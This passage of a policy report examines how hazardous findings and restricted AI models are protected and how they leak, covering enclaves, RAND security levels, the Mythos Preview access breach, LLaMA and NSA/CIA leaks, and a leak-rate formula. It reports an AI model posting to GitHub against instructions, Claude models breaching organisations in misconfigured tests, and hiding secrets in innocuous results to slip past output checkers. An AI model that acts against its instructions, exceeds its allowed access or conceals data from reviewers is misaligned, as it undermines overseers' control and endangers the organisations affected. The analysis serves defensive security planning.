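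The reference site *Output Checking* warns that approved results can still reveal more than anyone intended. Suppose one table counts 48 patients with a rare disease in a county, and another, released a month later, leaves out one clinic and counts 47. Each table is harmless on its own, but subtracting one from the other shows that the clinic has exactly one such patient. Two checkers who see only the second table will probably miss this.

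An enclave would suit some hazardous findings very well. An engineer who wants to test her screening software on Microsoft's redesigned toxins could send the program to an enclave and get back the percentage it caught, without ever receiving the sequences. She would probably want to see the ones her software missed, though, and somebody would have to decide whether to show her.

OpenSAFELY protects individual patients' records and releases averages, which are usually harmless. But with a dataset on how changes to a virus affect its spread, a summary may be the most dangerous part. A list of the few most important changes would be short and well within the limits on file size. The checkers would need to be virologists, and they would have the same trouble estimating misuse as reviewers of papers do.

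A dishonest user could also hide a secret in results that look ordinary. Each link in a protein chain is one of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 300 contains about 1,300 bits of information, which would fit in a table of 50 eight-digit numbers. Rounding the numbers leaves less room, and OpenSAFELY's logs would help an investigator later, but a ten-minute review is unlikely to find the hidden message. Predictive models pose a related problem, and OpenSAFELY's *Policies for researchers* sensibly says that checkers may refuse to release one if its files are too large for them to assess.

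### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of security, each corresponding to a kind of attacker that a developer at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
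| 4 | The ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues envision an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and backed by state infrastructure. RAND claims only that a level 5 system could plausibly stop most such operations.

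An ordinary company can reach Level 3. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that RAND expects a developer to be able to put in place within six to 12 months. Level 5 requires the shielded buildings and isolated networks described above, plus chips that keep the weights secret from their host computer. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in the chips now on sale, which makers generally don't promise will resist physical attack. The Thiergart draft restricts the weight enclave to signed and tested code and requires two people to authorise critical operations. Staff would go through vetting in five grades, though the task force isn't sure that any private company can vet people well enough without government help.

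No developer publishes a verified level, so the public has to rely on estimates, and neither of the two here comes from an audit. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps doing some of level 4 and others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, puts the leading companies broadly at level 3, about where that trend would have taken them.

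A claim to have reached level 3 also depends on which insiders the company counts. The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* objects that Anthropic's security standard left out insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This group probably includes many people. The exclusion also matters for outside attacks, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access. The same post guesses that OpenAI was slightly above level 2.

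Better evidence would have to come from independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to outside audits, but finds that the safety frameworks of five large developers, including Anthropic, sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

### A finding that fits on one page

RAND's security levels for AI model weights assume that the secret is a very large file. In 2024 its researchers reasoned that a file measured in terabytes is hard to copy unnoticed, and they left out a model's architecture partly because it could leave "in the mind of an engineer". A software flaw or a toxic molecule is much more like the architecture, because one person could remember the details.

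RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better. These techniques have the same properties that make many hazardous findings hard to protect, although the report is not about pathogens or ciphers. A technique may consist of a few lines of code and exist at once in a program, a set of notes, a chat message and several people's heads. Someone can reveal it in casual conversation. The researchers did not find that the most valuable techniques were easier to defend.

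They listed 44 ways for such a secret to get out and asked 20 experts how feasible each one was. The experts rated the human routes, such as spies who cultivate staff and employees who talk too freely, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. These ratings are opinions from a workshop and follow-up interviews, and nobody has counted actual thefts. Still, a better firewall probably wouldn't stop an employee from talking.

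The main remedy is to split the secret up so that few people know all of it. At level 2, the organisation tells only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds formal compartments with access lists, a ban on personal devices, and software that monitors staff for odd behaviour. At level 4, the operating system keeps the compartments apart, so a spy who gets hired can reach only one of them. Work moves to shielded, soundproofed rooms and isolated networks, and staff must report relationships and accept limits on foreign travel. The organisation may also give people slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. At level 5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, nobody works remotely, and some staff may have to live on site.

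A one-page finding is in some ways easier to protect than a weight file. A developer has to keep weights on running machines because customers and researchers use them constantly, but the holder of a one-page finding can print it, lock it in a safe and delete the file. A short finding may also need fewer readers, and it can sometimes be split into parts that are shared separately. Under the IBBIS tiers, for example, someone who holds only the redesigned sequences can't leak the screening results.

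RAND's ranking of attackers therefore applies to findings of any size, but much of the equipment designed to protect model weights does not. A cap on outgoing data, for example, does almost nothing to protect a secret that is a page long. For a short finding, the number of people who have read it probably matters more than the facility's physical security.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government will soon have to make choices of this kind. On 24 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an organisation that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100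 million in credits, model access and technical support. None of the companies' share is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biology models. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

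Stan reports that the government did not name a site, a director or a start date, or say what period the £100 million covers. The Cabinet Office also did not explain in its announcement how the lab will secure its computers, vet its staff or decide what to publish. Few organisations describe their security on the day they launch, so the omission proves little. But these questions will come up early, because anyone who builds a system to detect new pathogens will learn which ones it misses, and that information would be useful to an attacker.

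The companies' contribution makes one of these choices harder. OpenAI and Anthropic normally run their best models on machines outside the customer's building, which an isolated network can't reach. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out even AI coding assistants that run somewhere else. So either the companies install models on the lab's own computers, or staff keep their most sensitive work away from the models the lab exists to use, or staff send that work to the companies, whose own security then becomes part of the lab's.

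Few facilities are comparable to the lab, which the Cabinet Office calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. RAND's data centre is still only a design, and Thiergart's task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that no existing facility can make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the top operations of capable states. It wants the US government to start with small pilot sites that only run finished models. The nearest working equivalent may be the American national laboratory that keeps its epidemic model in-house.

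### What each facility stops

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that one should always assume people can get around any single safeguard. The table compares how well each kind of facility protects against the main ways secrets leak. It makes the optimistic assumption that staff follow the rules.

| Route | Accredited room | Isolated computers | Enclave like OpenSAFELY |
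|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | Hard if guards keep devices out | Hard, except on removable media | Hard, because users never receive the data |
| Theft over the internet | Little risk if nothing inside is connected | Stops most of it | Some risk, because jobs arrive from outside |
| Casual sharing | Stops eavesdropping inside, but not talk outside | Little effect | Users have little to share except results |
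| Memory | No protection | No protection | Good against users, none against staff who see the data |
| Determined insider | Slower if two people must be present | Slower if two people must approve transfers | Users leave a trail, but the operator's staff remain a risk |
| Inference from approved results | Depends on who reviews what leaves | Depends on who reviews what leaves | The main weakness |
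| Compromised supplier | Little protection | Little protection | Little protection |

The enclave protects best against leaks from users' memory, because the user never sees the secret. But it only works for findings that a computer can use on someone's behalf. A person who has to understand how a cipher fails in order to replace it needs to read the explanation. After that, the best protections are limiting the number of readers and relying on their discretion.

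Suppliers can also disrupt access without being dishonest. Since January 2026, OpenSAFELY has had to keep research access closed to the records held by Optum, one of its two data suppliers, while Optum and NHS England settle who pays.

### Money, delay and missing colleagues

The cost of secure facilities varies enormously. NHS England charges £25,000 for each OpenSAFELY project, and Wellcome recently put £17 million into expanding the platform. IFP expects full-scale level 5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Protecting a one-page finding would cost far less, but an organisation would still have to pay for a room, guards and vetting, and would lose any work that staff could otherwise have done at home.

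Delay can matter more than money. OpenSAFELY's applicants had until 30 April 2026 to apply and were due to hear by 31 May, which is tolerable for a study of asthma but very slow for an outbreak. Thiergart's task force started with shielded buildings and specialised chips because they take years to build.

An easily overlooked drawback of secure facilities is that some staff can't enter them. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry and notes that a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also thinks that compartmentalising information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were necessary against capable states and very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.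 Those with backgrounds in intelligence tended to regard shielded rooms as essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

In biology, this exclusion could do direct harm. Very few staff at the foreign flu laboratories that needed the withheld details in 2012 could have obtained clearance to enter a secure room in the United States. An enclave is easier for them to use because they can send code from anywhere. But a health official who wants to know which mutations to look for in wild birds needs to see the list of mutations.

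## How have controlled findings and restricted AI systems leaked?

A leak here means that withheld material reaches people who weren't cleared for it, whether through theft, error or an insider's choice. In most known leaks, someone with permission to use the material passed it on, a supplier guarded it less carefully than its owner did, or the owner left it publicly accessible, so nobody had to break into a guarded room or an isolated network. Very few leaks of dangerous scientific results are on record, so most of the evidence comes from leaks of software exploits and AI models.

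### A contractor and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement.

Many people already had legitimate access. Anthropic named 11 outside partners at launch and admitted about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at these companies could probably use the model. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely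 with every organisation Anthropic added.

The reported route went through a contractor rather than any of the Glasswing partners. One member of the forum worked for the contractor, and TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* describes this person as having permission to evaluate Anthropic's models on another company's behalf. The group combined that access with a correct guess about where the new model was hosted, helped by information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment start-up that handles data for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool that Mercor used. If this is right, Anthropic's secret depended on the security of two suppliers, the contractor and Mercor, and of a tool that Mercor had chosen.

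Anthropic confirmed much less than this. In the table below, Anthropic's account comes from its statements to reporters, including those in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The other account comes from Bloomberg's report, partly as other outlets relayed it.

| Question | What Anthropic said | What Bloomberg's source and evidence indicated |
|---|---|---|
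| Did outsiders use the model? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, regularly since 7 April |
| How did they reach it? | The report concerned a supplier's environment | Through a contractor's access and a guess about the model's location |
| How far did they get? | It had detected nothing beyond the supplier's environment | They had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models |
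| What did they do with it? | It gave no account of their use | Harmless tasks such as building simple websites |
| Did their access end? | It had not said by late April | They still had access when Bloomberg published |

Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it reveals little about what members did with it when no journalist was watching. Many other outlets carried the story, but nearly all were repeating Bloomberg, so their coverage adds little evidence.

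The accounts also differ on why the group did not misuse the model. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) mentions only that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity, and The Next Web describes its members as curious. Tom's Hardware reports that they kept to simple requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them and shut them out. Both motives could be true, but the second would mean the group knew how to avoid the monitoring Anthropic relied on.

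At the end of April, the AI news site VKTR reported that the investigation was continuing and that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in or whether it had revoked their access. The company doesn't appear to have published an outcome since. Despite the breach, Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries by late May, according to CyberScoop figures cited in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

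Anthropic's wording suggests but does not establish that it first learned of the breach from Bloomberg. If so, the breach went unnoticed for 14 days. No known harm followed. Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China must have done so already. That doesn't follow, because the forum had a contractor among its members and Chinese intelligence may not have. However, a capable state could probably have recruited such a contractor, and it would not have revealed its access to a journalist.

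Another supplier problem came to light in October. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's internal network in under 12 hours, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Cathedral was testing the network under a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Security researchers blamed poor basic precautions around third-party software. Cathedral reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, but not the models' source code or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

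That response is much better than the April case suggests. But a company that protects its models well may still discuss a hazardous finding in the same places Cathedral reached.

### Documents left in the open

Information about Mythos had already leaked before the April breach. In March 2026, before announcing the model, Anthropic left unpublished documents about it in a database that anyone could access. Fortune was the first to report that the model existed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It isn't clear how long the documents had been exposed by then.

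An owner can easily overlook this kind of mistake because security software looks for stolen passwords and unusual logins, and someone can read an open database without logging in. The owner may find out only when a reader publishes something or points out the mistake.

The documents revealed that a more capable model was coming but gave no one access to it, and no serious harm is known to have followed. The leak was closer to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard than to a data hazard. The forum that later gained access to Mythos existed to collect information about unreleased AI models. Its members may have known what to look for before the launch because of news of the exposure, although no evidence shows that they learned of the model this way.

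Detecting an exposed document quickly limits how many people see it, but doesn't help much if one of them shares it, as Calif found with its video of the PHP attack.

### The LLaMA weights

In 2023, Meta released its LLaMA models under a simple form of controlled access, and somebody got around it almost immediately. The models are weak by current standards, but the leak is still a useful example of how controlled access can fail.

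Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It published a paper describing them but offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories could apply. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so removing the original copy doesn't stop the spread.

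The leak was public from the start, so Meta learned of it quickly. It asked websites to remove copies, but this had little effect on copies people had already downloaded. Within days, programmers had adapted the smallest model to run on ordinary laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that criminals could use the models for fraud, malware and harassment.

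It is hard to tell how much of that the leak caused. In July 2023 Meta let the public download a better model, Llama 2, on terms that allowed most commercial uses. Anyone who misused a Meta model after that didn't need the leaked one. The leak therefore gave outsiders a model of this kind perhaps four months early, and researchers outside the approved institutions did a lot of legitimate work in that time.

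Meta's licence could deter recipients from sharing the weights but couldn't prevent it. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy, as RAND suggests for sensitive documents, might have identified the source of the leak, though it would not have undone it.

A recipient can leak material without being dishonest. The consultant who posted the PHP catalogue numbers, for instance, thought he was free to share them.

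### The exploits stolen from American agencies

The most damaging leak of this kind began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools that security researchers attribute to the NSA. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the tools may have been outside the agency's control for about three years. One of them exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewalls that Cisco hadn't known about, so its customers were exposed until the company could write a fix.

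On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published another batch of stolen NSA hacking tools, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the exploit became public, but many users couldn't install it in that time. The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to weigh the risk of keeping such a flaw secret.

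On 12 May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded payment. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts that run hospitals and other services, and the National Audit Office reported an estimate that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

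NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered many companies through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread through their networks, partly by using EternalBlue. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House assessed the damage at about $10 billion.

The leak can't account for all the harm from WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had Microsoft's patch. A capable programmer might have worked out the flaw WannaCry used by studying the patch, as attackers now routinely do. But the leak gave the attackers a finished tool, and WannaCry appeared only four weeks later.

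Investigators have never publicly established who took the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in August 2016, had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. He pleaded guilty to keeping it and was sentenced to nine years in prison, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Even if he had no connection with them, he was able to keep removing files under rules far stricter than most companies could impose.

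Others may have obtained some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group often linked to China had used versions of some of them by March 2016. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools from captured network traffic, perhaps after the NSA used them on a target the group was watching. If so, the NSA leaked the exploits by using them. An intelligence agency can't benefit from an exploit without taking this risk, which doesn't arise when a hazardous finding is locked away unused.

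### The CIA's hacking tools

In April 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer who had helped build its hacking tools, copied documents about such tools from a closed agency network after falling out with colleagues and managers. The CIA learned of the theft about 11 months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the documents on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered offences involving images of child sexual abuse.

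Senator Ron Wyden released part of the CIA's internal review in 2020. The reviewers found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that most of its sensitive hacking tools weren't kept in separate compartments. They could not tell how much data Schulte had taken, with estimates ranging from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. They also acknowledged that if he had given the data to a hostile state that kept it secret, the CIA might still not have known of the theft.

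Prosecutors said the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged its ability to gather intelligence. No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks initially held back most of the working code, so the public could read about the tools but often couldn't use them. Defenders also learned from the documents. Cisco, for example, used them to find a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches.

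Anthropic expects similar threats. In its stock market filing, it names states and company insiders as possible thieves, and warns that people might take jobs under false identities or pressure its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't evidence that anyone has tried. It does show that Anthropic takes the threat from insiders seriously, though critics say its security standard left them out.

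### A talk before the review

The bird flu findings were first disclosed openly, without breaking any rule. In September 2011, three months before the American biosecurity board recommended withholding the details, Ron Fouchier described his team's airborne H5N1 virus to scientists at a flu conference in Malta. Journalists reported the talk within weeks.

The talk wasn't strictly a leak, because nobody had yet decided to withhold anything. But it established that such a virus was possible and gave a rough idea of how the team had made it. When the board later met, it could still protect the full methods and data, but not the idea.

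No known misuse followed from the talk or the full paper. More generally, scientists usually discuss results in laboratory meetings, on posters and in emails to collaborators before they write a manuscript, and any of these can reach people whom a review board would have excluded. RAND's framework partly deals with this because its first questions apply when a project is still a proposal. A team that expects a hazardous result can agree in advance not to present it, but an unexpected one may still come up in conversation before anyone recognises the hazard.

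### AI agents that publish things

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, against its instructions. An agent that can read restricted files and write to the internet can leak them much as an insider could, but it may do so without intending harm or understanding why the material is secret. Telling it not to publish therefore gives limited protection, and removing its access to the internet or the restricted files would work better.

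### Leaks that nobody counts

The public cases can't show how often restricted material leaks, because they are mostly ones that someone chose to reveal.

| Leak | How the public learned of it | Time from leak to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| NSA exploits | The Shadow Brokers published them | Perhaps three years for the first batch |
| CIA tools | WikiLeaks published documents about them | About 11 months |
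| LLaMA weights | Someone posted them on a message board | None |
| Access to Mythos Preview | Someone who knew about the group told Bloomberg | 14 days |
| Anthropic's unpublished documents | Fortune reported on them | Unknown |

The public record overrepresents activists and people who want to show off, because they tend to make themselves known, unlike spies and criminals who want to keep using an exploit. It probably also makes leaks look rarer and shorter than they are, because the table can't include leaks that are still undiscovered, however long they have lasted.

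If owners notice half of all secret leaks and disclose one in five of those they notice, and the public knows of ten, there were probably about 100. These fractions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the public count is too low whenever either fraction is less than one.

There is some evidence that organisations miss intrusions. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests, and two of them didn't notice until Anthropic told them (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, but it had left out some sessions. Those contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). These were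 intrusions by AI models rather than leaks of findings, but a company looking for a leak would have to search the same kinds of records, and Anthropic's extensive review still missed an incident.

Other biases make leaks look more common than they are. In June a false claim spread online that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems. Senator Mark Warner had been describing an authorised test, as the Economist editor who had quoted him later clarified, according to IBTimes UK. Successful embargoes also get almost no news coverage, although software researchers keep a great many flaws quiet until a patch is ready. Because the record omits some leaks but nearly all the successes, a reader of the news could easily conclude that embargoes usually fail.

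For these reasons, the cases are better evidence of how material leaks than of how often it leaks. The routes they show may also be unrepresentative, since a foreign spy probably leaves less evidence than a contractor who shares his access with an online forum.

### Using a model and holding a document

Outsiders obtained different things in the Mythos and LLaMA cases, though the two are often described in the same words. People who downloaded LLaMA had the model itself, which Meta couldn't take back. Members of the forum could apparently only use Mythos on someone else's computers, so Anthropic could end their access once it found how they got in. A developer can cut off this kind of access quickly and on a large scale. IBTimes UK reports that in June, after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the company shut down commercial access to its newest models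 within hours.

The intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced and can request more until the access ends. Mythos needed about 60 hours to find its attack on the HAWK signature scheme, so in 14 days it could have completed five projects of that length one after another. The computing for that attack cost $100,000, and a bill that size on a contractor's account should have attracted attention, though smaller searches would have been easier to hide.

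Closing accounts also works poorly against someone who can open new ones. In September Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their own customers' prompts to Claude and present the answers as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this exposed sensitive military and government data. These are a company's allegations against its competitors. If they are accurate, access controls can fail repeatedly without anyone stealing a file, and the customers who typed the prompts may have had their own secrets exposed.

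The harm from leaked access depends a lot on how soon the developer notices. If a document leaks, a developer who notices early can warn defenders, but usually can do little to stop people from reading the copies.

### Biological findings under tiered access

There appears to be no public case of a leak from a tiered access scheme for biological findings. This is mildly reassuring at most, because the IBBIS scheme for Microsoft's protein study opened only in October 2025 and covers the material from one paper. IBBIS also might never learn that a recipient had passed on a copy.

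A short record without leaks would be weak evidence of security even if every leak came to light. If 30 people each held files for a year, and each had a one-in-ten chance of leaking them in that time, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of no leaks (0.9 to the thirtieth power). With ten people, the chance would be 35 per cent. Thieves may also have little interest in the present material now that screening companies have a fix. A method for making a virus more contagious would tempt them more, and no tiered scheme is known to have held such a method for long.

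The best-known insider case in biology involved a pathogen rather than a research finding. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI spent years pursuing a different scientist before concluding that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher with authorised access to anthrax at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

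## How much protection is left once leaks and rediscovery are counted?

The known leaks don't show how often restricted findings get out, so anyone deciding whom to trust with one has to guess. A short formula turns these guesses into an estimate of the exclusive period, which is the time from when a finding is made until it reaches people who weren't cleared for it, either through a leak or because someone else makes the same finding.

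### Adding up the risks

Suppose that *n* people hold a finding and each leaks it, deliberately or not, at an average rate of *a* times a year. They work at *m* organisations, and intruders steal the finding from each organisation at a rate of *b* a year. Outsiders rediscover it at a rate of *r* a year. If all these events are independent and their rates stay constant, the rates add up to *an* + *bm* + *r*. A secret has to survive every day in turn, so its chance of lasting shrinks exponentially. The chance that the finding is out by time *T*, in years, is

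1 − exp(−(*an* + *bm* + *r*)*T*)

and the mean exclusive period is 1/(*an* + *bm* + *r*).

The table below uses invented rates for illustration, with *a* = 0.0005, *b* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.3. At these rates, a group of 2,000 people would leak the finding about once a year, an organisation would lose it to intruders once in 50 years, and an outsider would rediscover it after a little over three years on average.

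| | Wide sharing | Narrow sharing | Perfect secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 50 | Nobody who could leak |
| Organisations | 40 | 2 | None that intruders could breach |
| Leaks by people, a year | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Thefts, a year | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Rediscoveries, a year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total rate | 2.1 | 0.365 | 0.3 |
| Mean exclusive period | 5.7 months | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
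| Chance of exposure within a year | 88% | 31% | 26% |

Even perfect secrecy leaves a 26 per cent chance of exposure within a year, because outsiders can make the same discovery independently. Narrow sharing raises that chance only slightly. Under narrow sharing, rediscovery would expose the finding before a leak did in 82 per cent of cases (0.3 divided by 0.365), so a small, careful group has little to gain from better security. Under wide sharing, rediscovery would come first in 14 per cent of cases.

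The table makes wide sharing look reckless because it leaves out the usual purpose, which is to build a defence sooner. Suppose that 2,000 people can build and install a defence in three months, while 50 people need 18 months. The chance of exposure before the defence is ready is then 41 per cent with wide sharing and 42 per cent with narrow sharing. Wide sharing multiplies the rate of exposure by about 5.75, so it lowers this chance only if the defence arrives more than 5.75 times as fast. In this example it arrives six times as fast, so the chance is slightly lower.

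Two plans with the same chance of exposure can allow very different amounts of harm. If the finding gets out before the defence is ready, people are unprotected for at most three months under wide sharing, but could be unprotected for nearly 18 months under narrow sharing. Averaged over all outcomes, including those with no exposure, the unprotected period is about 20 days with wide sharing and a little over four months with narrow sharing. If harm grows with time, wide sharing is clearly better in this example.

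When no defence is possible, however, each extra recipient shortens the exclusive period without any benefit, unless the recipient has some other need for the finding. Secrecy can only delay exposure, and not for very long when *r* is 0.3. After ten years, the chance of exposure is 97 per cent with narrow sharing and 95 per cent even with perfect secrecy.

If a finding were very hard to reproduce, with *r* at 0.01, the mean exclusive period would be 100 years with perfect secrecy, 13 years with narrow sharing and less than seven months with wide sharing. The number of recipients therefore matters most for findings that nobody can patch and few people could rediscover, which might well include a new method for making a virus more contagious.

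### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they often have a common cause. If all 40 organisations kept the finding with the same cloud company, and thieves could reach it only through that company, the total theft rate might be 0.02 a year. Adding up the organisations' separate rates would give 0.8 and overstate the risk. The risk can also be understated if a holder is left out, and contractors are easy to leave out, as the Mythos Preview case suggests.

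Uncertainty about the rates has a similar effect to a common cause. Suppose the holders think the total rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.7 per year. The average rate, 2.1, would give an 88 per cent chance of exposure within a year. But the two possible rates give chances of 39 and 98 per cent, which average 68 per cent. A forecast based on the average rate therefore overstates the risk when the true rate is unknown.

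The formula also counts an exposure whenever an outsider gets the finding. A researcher who rediscovers a software flaw and privately reports it to the maker may do no harm, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on danger than to an estimate of it.

Finally, real rates change over time, so the general version of the formula replaces the rate multiplied by time with the accumulated total. Holding a finding for a year at a rate of 0.2 per year and then for six months at a rate of 1.0 per year gives a total of 0.7, which means a 50 per cent chance of exposure.

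### How often do people leak?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure the leak rate. Grimes, a physicist who wanted to know whether large conspiracies could last, used three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, for which he assumed 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 insiders and 25 years). The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory (500 insiders and six years).

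Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solved for the leak rate per person. The results ranged from 4.09 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 2.45 × 10<sup>−4</sup> leaks per person per year. At those rates, 2,000 people would leak between 0.008 and 0.49 times a year, compared with 1.0 in the example, so the example assumes that people leak more often than in any of his cases.

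With his lowest rate and the rest of the example unchanged, the chance of exposure before the defence is ready falls to 24 per cent for wide sharing but only to 40 per cent for narrow sharing. If people are this discreet, the case for sharing widely is much stronger.

Problems with Grimes's method give good reason not to rely on these rates. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that he had used a formula for constant rates on groups whose size changed. As a result, some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which a cumulative probability cannot do. Grimes fixed the equations in *Correction* (2016), and his results for groups of constant size still stand. But even for those groups, his formula uses a yearly probability as if it were a rate, so the total can never exceed one leak a year,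 however many people know. This makes little difference for small groups, but it makes leaks from very large ones look less likely than his own figures imply.

The data are a bigger problem than the equations. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that there are only three cases, all American, and that the numbers of people are guesses. Grimes deliberately counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM to get the lowest plausible leak rate, but the real number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the rate would be about 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, a hundred times his figure and close to the one in the example.

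A second bias raises Grimes's estimate, because all three secrets he used came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can work out what share of secrets come out, and that professionals who divide up what they know may keep secrets much better than ordinary officials. Because the two biases work in opposite directions, it isn't clear whether Grimes's estimate is too high or too low.

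Hagen also draws on the philosopher David Coady to point out that a secret can serve its purpose without lasting forever. For example, an embargo on a software flaw known to 2,000 people only has to hold until users have installed the patch.

There is no comparable estimate for *b*, the rate at which intruders steal a finding from an organisation. In the example, one organisation adds as much risk through break-ins as 40 people add by leaking, so a bad guess about *b* could change the result as easily as a bad guess about *a*.

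### Rediscovery before capable AI

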